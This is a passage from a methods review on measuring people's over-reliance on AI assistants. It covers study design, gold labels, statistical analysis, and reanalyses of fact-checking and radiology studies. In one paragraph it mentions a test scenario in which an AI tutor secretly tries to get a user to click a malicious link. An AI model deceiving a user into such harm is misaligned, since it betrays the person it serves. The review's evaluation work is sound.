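Researchers can show reviewers the AI's answer along with the item, or ask them for their own answer first. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first answer. This design is less common elsewhere. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis, drew 236 of its 370 results from studies that showed the AI's output from the start and 114 from studies that asked for an answer first. The difference makes sense because Raees and Papangelis selected studies that measured appropriate reliance, and several common measures of it require a first answer.

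Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's shows when they change their minds, either abandoning a right answer for the AI's wrong one or correcting a wrong answer with the AI's help. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the first answer already matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply held the same view. In the running example, an unassisted first answer would conflict with the AI's on only 32.5 of 100 claims, and the person would be right on 11.25 of those.

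*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) argues that researchers can't separate reliance from what would have happened anyway unless they measure people both before and after they see the AI. This is true for a single verdict, but for averages a randomized unassisted group provides the comparison. In the running example, accuracy on AI-wrong claims drops from 75% without the assistant to 20% with it. This is over-reliance even if nobody answered before seeing the AI's verdict. The group comparison can't show how many verdicts changed in each direction. The assistant might have changed 55% of verdicts from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, or 75% from right to wrong and 20% from wrong to right.

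Asking reviewers to answer before they see the AI's output also changes how they behave. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately, and eight answered first. The answer-first group agreed less with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. When their first answer conflicted with the AI's, they changed it only 5% of the time.

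Accuracy was almost the same in the two groups, at 91% for radiologists who saw the AI's advice immediately and 90% for those who answered first. But agreement was higher among those who saw the advice immediately, with a kappa of 0.55 against 0.49. The groups were small, so these figures are uncertain, but they suggest that the timing of the advice can affect consistency while hardly changing accuracy.

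The safest choice is to show people the AI's output at the same point in the task as they will see it at work. According to *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market*, FDA guidance allows an answer-first design if doctors will consult the AI only after their own reading. If doctors will see its output from the start, the guidance recommends a crossover, in which each group reads once with the AI and once without, four weeks apart. The first answers in an answer-first design are also a doubtful substitute for answers from a separate unassisted group, because people who know that help is coming may try less hard.

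### Gold labels made without the AI

If the people who set the gold labels have seen the AI's answers, its mistakes can end up in the labels. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that when pathology experts revised an estimate after seeing one from an AI, they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate on average. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a similar risk in pre-annotation, where an AI suggests labels for people to check.

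Contaminated labels make assistance look better than it is. Suppose the labelers in the running example accepted the AI's answer on 5 of the 15 claims it got wrong. Reviewers who also accepted those answers would count as right, and reviewers who rejected them would count as wrong.

Labels based on human consensus can have the opposite bias. If the AI is right about a claim and most experts are wrong, the AI and everyone who followed it count as wrong. The last row of the table covers the case where this happened on 5 of the 85 claims the AI got right.

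| Gold labels | AI alone | Unassisted | Assisted | Apparent gain from assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 85% | 75% | 83.75% | 8.75 points |
| Labelers copied 5 AI errors | 90% | 72.5% | 86.75% | 14.25 points |
| Labelers made 5 errors of their own | 80% | 72.5% | 79.25% | 6.75 points |

The last row probably understates the problem, because claims that fool experts are likely to fool unassisted reviewers too, and those reviewers' mistakes would then count as correct answers.

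*G4 & the balanced metric family* describes a common approach in medicine, where experts who take no other part in the study set the reference standard. In Playford and colleagues' study, a panel judged all 200 scans before anyone ran the AI on them. Jain and colleagues used the majority label of three trained fact-checkers as their standard. The fact-checkers came from a different pool than the people who wrote the assistant's training examples, so the assistant had less chance to learn the fact-checkers' personal habits.

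Independent experts can still disagree. Fogliato and colleagues labelled each X-ray with the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists, but those radiologists agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.44), partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult images, so some participants who were marked wrong may have been right. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on the kinds of finding where they expected the least disagreement. Where possible, it is better to base labels on something other than opinion, such as a biopsy or a test that runs the code.

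Researchers who recheck labels that conflict with the AI's answer should also recheck a random sample of the labels that match it. Rechecking only the conflicting labels can change the AI's score on an item from wrong to right but never the reverse, so it favors the AI even if every correction is justified.

### Enough items that the AI gets wrong

A study with 200 items and a 90% accurate AI has only 20 AI-wrong items, and everything it can find out about over-reliance depends on those 20. Some wrong answers are easy to spot, while others fool almost everyone. Suppose that the chance of a correct judgment varies between AI-wrong items with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then, even if the researchers knew the exact chance for each of the 20 items, the 95% interval for AI-wrong items in general would be

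±1.96 × 0.3 / √20 = ±0.13, or 13 points

Adding reviewers only brings the interval closer to this limit. The following figures assume equally skilled reviewers and an average accuracy of 50% on items the AI got wrong.

| Judgments per item | 95% interval for accuracy on 20 AI-wrong items |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±21.9 points |
| 5 | ±15.3 points |
| 20 | ±13.7 points |
| 100 | ±13.3 points |

To reduce the limit to ±5 points, the study would need 139 items that the AI gets wrong, or about 1,390 items in total if the AI is wrong on a tenth of them.

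Over-reliance is a difference between two conditions, with and without the AI, so using the same items in both can give a more precise estimate. If each condition has its own 20 AI-wrong items, and item difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.3 in both, the interval for the difference is ±18.6 points, however many reviewers take part. If both conditions use the same 20 items, and the correlation between item difficulty with and without the AI is 0.7, the interval shrinks to ±10.2 points.

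Researchers can also run the AI on a large pool of items and include more of those it gets wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used sets of ten reasoning problems in which the AI was right on six and wrong on four, without altering its answers. The problems were also fairly difficult, to avoid what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls a ceiling effect, where people do so well alone that the AI can't improve their scores.

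The results then need reweighting. If half the claims in the running example were AI-wrong, assisted reviewers would be right on 57.5% and unassisted reviewers on 75%, so the assistant would appear to make reviewers much less accurate. Weighting the AI-right and AI-wrong claims by their real shares, 85% and 15%, brings the figure for assisted reviewers back to 83.75%.

Weighting by group works only if the researchers chose items at random within the AI-right and AI-wrong groups. If they picked the hardest items in each group, no weighting will recover the accuracy on ordinary items.

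Another way to find the AI's errors is to choose items on which it has low confidence, but this misses the errors it makes with high confidence. In the DeepMind study, the assistant was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. The 280 sentences with the lowest confidence contained only about 111 of those errors. Reviewers might find the other 125 harder to reject, especially if they can see the confidence score.

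The type of error matters too. In Playford and colleagues' study, the AI flagged all 100 severe cases and 18 of the 50 moderate ones. Any errors were therefore false alarms, so the study couldn't test whether cardiologists would notice a severe case that the AI had missed.

A more serious problem with adding AI-wrong items is that reviewers may notice how often the assistant is wrong. People who see it fail on four items out of ten will probably trust it less than people who see it fail on one. Reweighting can't correct for this, because it works only if reviewers treat each item as they would in the normal mix. Each reviewer should also get the items in a different random order. *Bias in the Loop* cites evidence that people rely on a system more, and make more errors, if they see its strengths before its weaknesses.

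With enough reviewers, a study can include many AI-wrong items while each person sees only a few. Suppose each reviewer judges 40 items, including 4 from a pool of 139 AI-wrong items. Then 174 reviewers are enough to get five judgments of each AI-wrong item, and each reviewer still works with an assistant that is 90% accurate. This is feasible for online fact-checking but not for a study with five cardiologists.

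### Analysis with reviewers and items as random effects

The easiest mistake in the analysis is to count every judgment as independent. If 5 assisted reviewers each judge the same 100 claims, treating the 500 judgments as independent gives a 95% interval of ±3.2 points, while the variance components above give ±7.2. The mistake is worse with 50 reviewers, because the interval appears to be ±1.0 when it is really ±5.5. The added reviewers judge the same claims, so their judgments add much less information than independent ones would.

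A mixed-effects logistic regression avoids this. It models the log odds of a correct judgment, which is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

log odds = baseline + assistance + AI-wrong + assistance × AI-wrong + reviewer + item

The product term measures how much the effect of assistance differs between AI-wrong and AI-right items. The reviewer and item terms are random effects, so the model treats these reviewers and items as samples from larger populations. The model should also let the effect of assistance vary between reviewers and between items, since an AI error may be persuasive on one claim and obvious on another.

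Published analyses often include only one of the two random effects. Jain and colleagues tested over-reliance with a random effect for participants but none for sentences. All their conditions used the same sentences, so differences in sentence difficulty partly cancel out, but differences in how misleading the assistant was from sentence to sentence do not. I expect their strongest results (p < .001) to be more likely to hold up in a model with both effects than the borderline one (p = .042). Fogliato and colleagues calculated standard errors by resampling radiologists but not X-rays, so their standard errors show how much the results might vary with other radiologists reading the same 40 images.

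Leaving out a reviewer can also change the conclusion. In Playford and colleagues' study, the improvement in AUC was not significant with all five cardiologists (p = 0.064), but it became significant after they removed the one whose accuracy had worsened with the AI (p = 0.005). They were right to label this analysis exploratory, because removing reviewers who did badly with the AI is bound to make the AI look more helpful.

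The consistency estimate needs its own confidence interval. Ten reviewers form 45 pairs, but these pairs aren't independent, since each reviewer belongs to nine of them. One solution is to resample whole reviewers and whole items many times and recalculate the agreement each time.

### Checklist

- Run the assisted and unassisted conditions at the same time, and score the AI alone and the "always accept" rule on the same items.
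- Recruit reviewers who resemble the people who will do the real work, and have several of them judge each item.
- Have some reviewers judge some items again after about four weeks.
- Save every AI output that a reviewer sees, and decide in advance whether everyone will see the same one.
- Show the AI's answer at the point where people would see it at work.
- Set the gold labels before anyone involved has seen the AI's answers, and record how often the labelers disagreed.
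- Count the AI-wrong items before recruiting anyone, and check that they include both false alarms and misses.
- If AI-wrong items are overrepresented, record by how much, reweight the results, and keep the error rate that each reviewer sees close to the real one.
- Record unanswered items as unanswered. In the court study, the website marked any requirement left unfinished at the time limit as satisfied, which could turn a lack of time into a correct answer.
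- Write down the rules for excluding reviewers before collecting data.
- Include random effects for both reviewers and items, and report accuracy and consistency separately, each with an interval.

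## Comparing items the AI got right with items it got wrong

Overall accuracy with an assistant is an average over AI-right and AI-wrong items. Let a be the AI's accuracy, h₁ the accuracy of assisted reviewers on AI-right items, and h₀ their accuracy on AI-wrong items. Then

team accuracy = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₀

In the running example, a is 85%, h₁ is 95% and h₀ is 20%, so overall accuracy is 83.75%. A group with an h₁ of 85% and an h₀ of about 77% would have the same overall accuracy, but it would catch most of the assistant's mistakes, while the reviewers in the running example catch only a fifth of them. Readers can't see this difference in a study that reports only overall accuracy.

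Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, approach the same problem through "adherence", the share of AI recommendations that people accept. In one of their hypothetical cases, the AI is right 70% of the time, and two kinds of explanation both raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one kind, people accept 30% of recommendations, down from 50%, but choose them well. With the other, they accept 90%, and the AI was right on all of the 10% they reject.

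Adherence also helps test whether people can recognize bad advice at all. Reviewers in the running example accept 92.75% of the assistant's verdicts. If they accepted that many at random, they would be right on only 79.9% of claims. They are actually right on 83.75%, so they have some ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. That ability is limited, since they accept 95% of the right verdicts and 80% of the wrong ones.

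### How the benefit depends on the AI's accuracy

Assistance in the running example adds 20 points of accuracy on each AI-right claim (75% to 95%) and costs 55 points on each AI-wrong claim (75% to 20%). Whether it helps overall depends on how many claims there are of each kind. The two effects cancel when

a = 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.20) = 73.3%

If h₁ and h₀ stay the same, assisted reviewers beat unassisted ones only when the AI is right on more than about 73% of claims.

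| AI's accuracy | Unassisted reviewers | Assisted reviewers | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 65% | Unassisted reviewers |
| 70% | 75% | 72.5% | Unassisted reviewers |
| 77% | 75% | 77.75% | Assisted reviewers |
| 85% | 75% | 83.75% | AI alone |
| 95% | 75% | 91.25% | AI alone |

Complementarity, where the team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, occurs only when the AI's accuracy is between 73.3% and 80%. Above 80%, reviewers overturn more correct verdicts than they fix wrong ones.

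h₁ and h₀ will probably change with the AI's accuracy, partly because people adjust to the assistant they have. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tended to rely too much on a highly skilled AI and too little on a less skilled one. Suppose the assistant's accuracy falls to 70%, and reviewers notice and start checking more. If h₁ drops to 88% and h₀ rises to 50%, they are right on 76.6% of claims, so assistance still helps slightly even though the AI is below the 73% line.

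Improving an assistant also changes which items it gets wrong. It will probably stop making the easy mistakes before the hard ones, so the remaining mistakes may be the ones most likely to fool people as well. The improved assistant could then have a lower h₀ even if reviewers were just as careful as before.

Reviewers also differ in how readily they defer to the AI, so the AI's error rate can change which reviewer looks better. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but couldn't discuss it with the AI. Participants differed nearly as much in how far they deferred to the AI as in their own judgment. Consider a hypothetical deferential reviewer with an h₁ (accuracy when the AI is right) of 98% and an h₀ (accuracy when the AI is wrong) of 10%, and a skeptical one with 90% and 50%. If the AI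 is right on 85% of claims, the deferential reviewer is more accurate overall (84.8% against 84%). If the AI is right on only 70%, the skeptical reviewer is more accurate (78% against 71.6%).

### Unassisted reviewers on the same items

Items that an AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people as well, so a low h₀ doesn't prove over-reliance. Jain and colleagues found that on sentences where their assistant had low confidence, unassisted reviewers were right on 71.3% of the ones the AI got right and 61.5% of the ones it got wrong. The gap was much larger in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, at 43.5% against 19.3%. None of these people had seen the AI's answer, so comparing h₁ with h₀ mixes up the effect of the assistant with the difficulty of the items. To separate the two, a researcher has to compare assisted with unassisted reviewers on the AI-right items and, separately,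 on the AI-wrong items.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people correctly overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. Explanations made no detectable difference, but to tell whether the advice itself did any harm, one would also need to know how often people would have been right on those items by themselves. If they would have been right on 40%, the advice did no harm, but if they would have been right on 70%, it lowered their accuracy by 30 points.

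The same study also shows how an overall score can mislead. Explanations raised "appropriate reliance" (accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on accepting advice was not detectably different for right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that they made people more selective. If the advice is usually right, accepting more of it raises the score even if people are no better at spotting mistakes.

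Riedl and Weidmann found over-reliance in the one-way advice data, where assisted people did worse than unassisted people on every item that the AI got wrong. In their main dataset, however, 667 people answered questions in math, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI model, and they improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself.

Conversation may really be better than one-way advice, since people can question the AI and have it correct itself. But an "AI-wrong" item means something different in each dataset. Everyone who got one-way advice on such an item saw the wrong answer. Some people in conversations may never have seen it, because a model that fails a question by itself may get it right after a helpful prompt.

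### Two ratios for changes of mind

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures that use only cases where the person and the AI disagree. People answer first, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer.

- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the final answer is right.
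- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the final answer is still right.

Both measures would be 100% for someone who always knew when to follow the AI. Both require the person's first answer, which shows whether the person and the AI disagreed. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the two agreed at first, including those where both started out wrong and the person ended up right, which they regard as collaboration rather than reliance.

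Suppose that in the running example reviewers give a first answer with their usual 75% accuracy, and nobody abandons an answer that the AI has confirmed. Then

h₁ = 0.75 + 0.25 × relative AI reliance

h₀ = 0.75 × relative self-reliance

An h₁ of 95% requires a relative AI reliance of 80%, and an h₀ of 20% requires a relative self-reliance of about 27%. These reviewers usually accept the AI's corrections, but they often give up a right answer when the AI is wrong.

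The second equation also shows that the ratios leave out a possible benefit of assistance. Under these assumptions, h₀ can never exceed 75%, so assistance can't help on AI-wrong claims. This makes sense if the assistant shows only a verdict. But if it also shows a quotation it found, someone who shares the AI's mistake might read the quotation and realize that both of them are wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right on 86% of reviews overall, but the researchers gave each person 16 chosen so that the AI was right on half. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw which words had influenced it.

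| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in relative AI reliance was borderline (p = 0.05), and the fall in relative self-reliance was not significant (p = 0.54). These results are too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that people weren't simply accepting more advice, which they drew because doing so would have lowered self-reliance significantly. Their test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +5 points for the change in self-reliance, so a fall as large as the 9-point rise in AI reliance would also fit the data.

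A study needs both ratios because they can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that listed important features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A researcher who measured only relative AI reliance would have recommended the examples without noticing the lower self-reliance.

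Raees and Papangelis list competing names for each outcome. For example, when a person starts out wrong and then follows correct advice, this is called "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Raees and Papangelis also found little research on whether the measures are valid across domains.

Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer, as the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study seemed to do. So the ratios may not apply to people who see the AI's advice from the start.

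### Fact-checking with and without the AI's verdict

Jain and colleagues compared assisted reviewers with a separate unassisted group, without asking the assisted reviewers for a first answer. After a first, unassisted wave on all 1,918 sentences, they ran one unassisted and nine assisted groups at the same time, with about 72 people in each. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, because the researchers planned to hand those to people.

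| What reviewers saw | All 280 sentences | AI-right | AI-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Full output with verdicts, no confidence score | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences. One figure caption gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but 67.3% is the number that fits the split.)

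Reviewers who saw the AI's full output did best on sentences the AI got right and very badly on those it got wrong. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because unassisted people did much better on the sentences the AI got wrong (p < .001). Reviewers also over-relied on the AI when they saw the full output with a confidence score, or only a verdict and a confidence score. Showing the verdict alone also lowered accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong, but the drop was not statistically significant.

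The evidence group, which saw only search results and quotations, scored 8 points higher than the unassisted group on sentences the AI got right and no lower on sentences it got wrong. It was the only assisted group that did significantly better than the unassisted group overall. Reviewers who saw search results alone scored 68.7%, which was little different from unassisted reviewers. The debate group, which saw an argument for each verdict, scored 64.9%. It showed no over-reliance on the AI, but it also did no better than the unassisted group when the AI was right. The researchers suggest that reviewers in the search-results and debate groups may have ignored the assistance.

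It makes sense that quotations are safer than a verdict, because a quotation can be accurate and useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. So the split measures something different for the evidence group, since Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by the AI's final verdict, which this group never saw. They acknowledge that sorting by whether the displayed information was correct would have been a better test of over-reliance.

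The result for evidence is also less certain than it looks. Its comparison with the unassisted group gave a p-value of .023, but this was one of nine such comparisons. If no kind of assistance had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one p-value that small would occur about 19% of the time. The evidence group did significantly better than two of the other assisted groups, debate and verdict with confidence, but not the other six. Although the evidence group showed no loss on AI-wrong sentences, the standard errors in the other groups suggest that a fall of five or six points would also fit the data.

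In another test, the researchers offered some reviewers double pay for reaching 80% accuracy. With this bonus, the evidence group scored 72.4% and the unassisted group 68.9%, not a significant difference. The bonus didn't eliminate over-reliance on the full output.

Evidence might not be the best choice on easier sentences. If the rates in the table held there, the full output would do better than evidence once the AI was right on more than about 74% of sentences, because its advantage on those sentences would outweigh its disadvantage on the rest. Jain and colleagues found that some other kinds of assistance beat evidence at higher confidence. So a ranking of assistants on hard items shouldn't be applied to all items.

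### Routing by confidence

Jain and colleagues also combined people and AI without showing either one the other's answer. They accepted the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 62%, and otherwise used the majority vote of unassisted reviewers. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, the majority vote was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI. Because these sentences are 14.6% of the set, using the vote on them raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3% (p = .012).

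Accuracy reached 91.3% when the reviewers who handled these sentences had search results and quotations. This is higher than either the people or the AI achieved alone, so it counts as complementarity. Assisted reviewers who judged all the sentences themselves were never more accurate than the AI.

The 91.3% figure may overstate what the evidence contributed, for two reasons. First, the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the results. Second, and more importantly, the unassisted votes came from the first wave, while the evidence-assisted votes came from a later experiment open to people who had already taken part, so the assisted reviewers had more practice.

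The final wave suggests that practice made a large difference. Unassisted reviewers were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3% in the ten-group experiment. Routing these sentences to unassisted reviewers gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%. This accounted for half of the two-point gain that had seemed to come from evidence. Giving the reviewers evidence raised overall accuracy only to 90.5%.

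This time, reviewers who saw the full output, with verdicts and confidence, were right on 70.0% of the low-confidence sentences, against 74.1% for unassisted reviewers (p = .004). In the earlier experiment, the same kind of assistance had helped reviewers slightly, though not significantly. A likely reason for the change is that the reviewers were better at the task this time, while the assistant was the same. People who can already judge a sentence correctly have less to gain from a right verdict and more to lose from a wrong one. The break-even accuracy for the assistant therefore rises as reviewers improve, and the results of testing it on new staff may not hold for experienced staff.

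### Two suggested answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested similar methods on a much wider range of questions. Its 1,886 items came from nine test sets covering expert knowledge, factual questions, long texts and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI. The researchers excluded one test set on which the AI was nearly perfect and used 40% of the remaining items to tune the method, which left 952 for the main test. The AI was right on 68.9% of these, and the majority vote of unassisted people was right on 49.9%.

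Routing hardly helped here, as the best method reached 69.3% accuracy, only 0.4 points above the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which items those were. On low-confidence items, the people's majority vote was right on 35.2% and the AI on 37.7%, so giving all of those items to people would have lowered accuracy. In Jain and colleagues' study, people were much more accurate than the AI on such items. The researchers estimated that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain of 0.4 points, so it provides almost no evidence about whether a gain that small is real.

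This comparison used 122 low-confidence items. One group of people worked unassisted, and another saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Three people from each group judged each item.

| | Items | Unassisted | With two suggestions | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 (+5.8 to +29.0) |
| AI-wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 (−2.2 to +12.7) |
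| All | 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 |

The researchers conclude that seeing the AI's answers caused over-reliance, because people's accuracy rose significantly when the AI was right but not when it was wrong. The table doesn't support this if over-reliance means doing worse with the assistant than without it. Accuracy on AI-wrong items went up, and the lower end of the interval is a fall of only about two points. (The interval is approximate, because it seems to treat 228 judgments as independent when they cover only 76 items.) A result from Jain and colleagues' study does fit that definition, since reviewers who saw the full output lost about 16 points on AI-wrong sentences.

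The table also doesn't show that suggestions were useless on items the AI got wrong. If the true gain on these items were 5.3 points, a study of this size would have only about a 28% chance of producing a significant result. An 80% chance would require about 950 judgments in each group, instead of 228. Because these items make up most of the set, their modest gain accounts for a third of the overall improvement.

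The claim can be tested directly by comparing the gain on AI-right items (17.4 points) with the gain on AI-wrong items (5.3 points). The difference is 12.1 points, and the published intervals imply a 95% interval for it of about −2 to +26. So it's likely, but not established, that suggestions helped more on AI-right items. The contrast looks stronger when measured by the share of people's errors that the suggestions removed, which was 31% on AI-right items and 7% on AI-wrong ones.

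Another piece of evidence is that people adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time on items the AI got right and 61% of the time on items it got wrong. When they adopted a suggestion on an item the AI got wrong, they were still right 22% of the time. This was possible because they saw two suggestions, and one could be right even when the AI's main answer was wrong. Some people might also have given the same answer without the suggestion.

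The other piece of evidence is more convincing. On 15 of the full set of 191 low-confidence items, neither suggestion was right, and most assisted people were wrong although most unassisted people had been right. Some of these items were tedious, and people may have accepted a wrong suggestion to avoid the work. So suggestions probably misled people on particular items. But a majority could be just two people out of three, so some majorities would change by chance. On 18 other items, most assisted people were right although neither suggestion was.

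The instructions allowed participants to use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely exclusively on AI. This also weakens every comparison with the unassisted group, because some of its members may have had quite a lot of help. The true effect of the suggestions could be larger or smaller than the table shows.

### Dividing a question into parts

The same researchers tested a method called subtask delegation. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones and answered them. People had to answer the parts on which it reported less than 80% confidence, and the model then combined everything into a final answer.

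Delegation did not improve accuracy overall. Compared with unassisted people, accuracy was 7.7 points lower on items the AI got right and 1.2 points higher on items it got wrong, but neither difference was significant. The researchers suggest that delegation carries less risk of over-reliance because people don't see the model's answers, but they also describe a screen that showed the model's proposed answers. A simpler explanation is that delegation didn't help on items the AI got right, so there was no gain for accuracy on the other items to fall short of.

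Results differed widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Delegation raised accuracy on questions about long stories from 37.5% to 62.5%, but it produced a wrong answer on every deception item. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to make a user click a malicious link. The model divided this conversation into ten questions about gardening and included none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people couldn't correct its mistake by answering them.

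### What many studies show together

The best-known meta-analysis on this subject, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), pooled the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human and the AI alone. They tended to fall short of that standard on decisions and exceed it on creative tasks. Teams usually beat both members when the human was stronger, and fell short of the AI when the AI was stronger. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

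Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) followed their earlier work with *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and updates automatically. They used AI agents to find and read the studies. They report results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 run |
|---|---|---|
| Results included | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
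| Team compared with the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two sets of studies hardly overlap, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is real. The running example has the same pattern.

The newer comparison with the better of human and AI is less secure than the comparison with humans alone, because only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. The studies also differ greatly, and they measure speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that providing an explanation was associated with larger gains over humans alone. This doesn't contradict the harm that Jain and colleagues found, because an explanation can raise the average while lowering accuracy on items the AI got wrong, and the pooled results don't separate those items from the ones it got right.

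The split does help explain why teams so often fall short of a strong AI. To beat the AI, reviewers have to correct more wrong verdicts than they spoil right ones:

(1 − a)·h₀ > a·(1 − h₁)

When the AI is right on 87.7% of items, as Jain and colleagues' assistant was, it gives about seven right verdicts for every wrong one. Reviewers who overrule 10% of the right verdicts would need to correct more than 71% of the wrong ones to be more accurate than the AI alone. On the low-confidence sentences, where the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, they would need to correct just over 15%. Routing works by giving people the items on which they can most easily improve on the AI, but it needs a confidence score that can be used to identify those items.

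## Letting reviewers withhold an answer, and checking their confidence

Reviewers who may answer "unsure" can do some of the routing themselves, by judging the items they feel confident about and passing the rest to someone else. The shares of right and wrong answers can then both rise, if reviewers answer "unsure" less often. This can't happen in a forced choice, where the two shares always add up to 100%.

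Here is a new invented case, in which two groups review the same 100 items.

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong | 20 | 24 |
| Withheld | 20 | 4 |
| Accuracy (right / all items) | 60% | 72% |
| Coverage (answers given / all items) | 80% | 96% |
| Answer precision (right / answers given) | 75% | 75% |

Accuracy rises by 12 points, but answer precision stays at 75%, and the assisted reviewers give four more wrong answers. A researcher who reports only accuracy will call this a clear improvement, even though a newspaper that prints whatever its fact-checkers decide will print more mistakes than before.

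Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what happens to the withheld items. Suppose they go to an expert who is right on 90% of them. The unassisted reviewers and the expert together get 60 + 18 = 78 items right, while the assisted reviewers and the expert get 72 + 3.6 = 75.6. Assistance makes the process slightly less accurate because the reviewers now answer items that the expert would more often get right. If the expert were right on less than 75% of the withheld items, assistance would help.

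Withholding also matters for AI-wrong items. Suppose that, on 15 such items, one group gets 3 right and 12 wrong, while another gets 3 right, withholds 9 and gets 3 wrong. Both have an accuracy of 20%, but the second group gave only 3 wrong answers instead of 12. Studies that allow "unsure" should therefore report the numbers of right, wrong and withheld answers separately for AI-right and AI-wrong items.

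### Believing truth and avoiding error

Philosophers noticed long ago that these are different goals. In "The Will to Believe" (1896), William James called knowing the truth and avoiding error two separate commandments. Someone could believe every truth by believing everything, but would also believe many falsehoods, and someone who avoided all mistakes by believing nothing would know nothing. James thought people could reasonably differ in how they weigh the two, and he was fairly relaxed about error himself.

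Alvin Goldman, in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), turned the two goals into standards for judging ways of forming beliefs. A method is reliable if a high proportion of the beliefs it produces are true. It is powerful if it produces true answers to many of the questions a person wants to settle. Goldman's reliability corresponds to answer precision, and power corresponds to accuracy. (This is a different sense of "reliable" from the one in which a rusty scale is unreliable and a biased one can be perfectly reliable.)

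Psychologists met the same problem in research on memory. Someone who correctly recalls 10 of the 20 words on a list, and reports no others, scores 50% on the share of the list recalled but 100% on the share of reported words that are correct. Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith (1996) called the first measure quantity and the second accuracy. Their "accuracy" is answer precision in this report, and their "quantity" is closer to this report's accuracy, so their results are easy to misread.

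In their model, a person thinks of a candidate answer, estimates how likely it is to be right, and reports it only if the estimate exceeds a threshold that depends on the payoffs. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) summarizes the finding that people withhold more answers as the penalty for errors increases. A higher threshold will improve answer precision only if the person's estimates are at least somewhat related to whether the answers are right.

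### Comparing reviewers at the same coverage

Answer precision depends on coverage, so a fair comparison holds coverage fixed. To match the unassisted group's 80% coverage in the example, a researcher would remove the assisted reviewers' 16 least confident answers. If 75% of those answers are right, as with the rest, the assisted group is left with 60 right and 20 wrong, the same as the unassisted group. The assistant would then have made people more willing to answer but no more accurate.

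The full comparison is made at every level of coverage, so researchers need a best guess and a confidence rating for every item, including those where the reviewer withheld an answer. They then sort each reviewer's answers from most to least confident and work down the list. At each point they plot coverage on the horizontal axis and the share of answers so far that are wrong on the vertical axis.

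The next table continues the example with invented confidence ratings.

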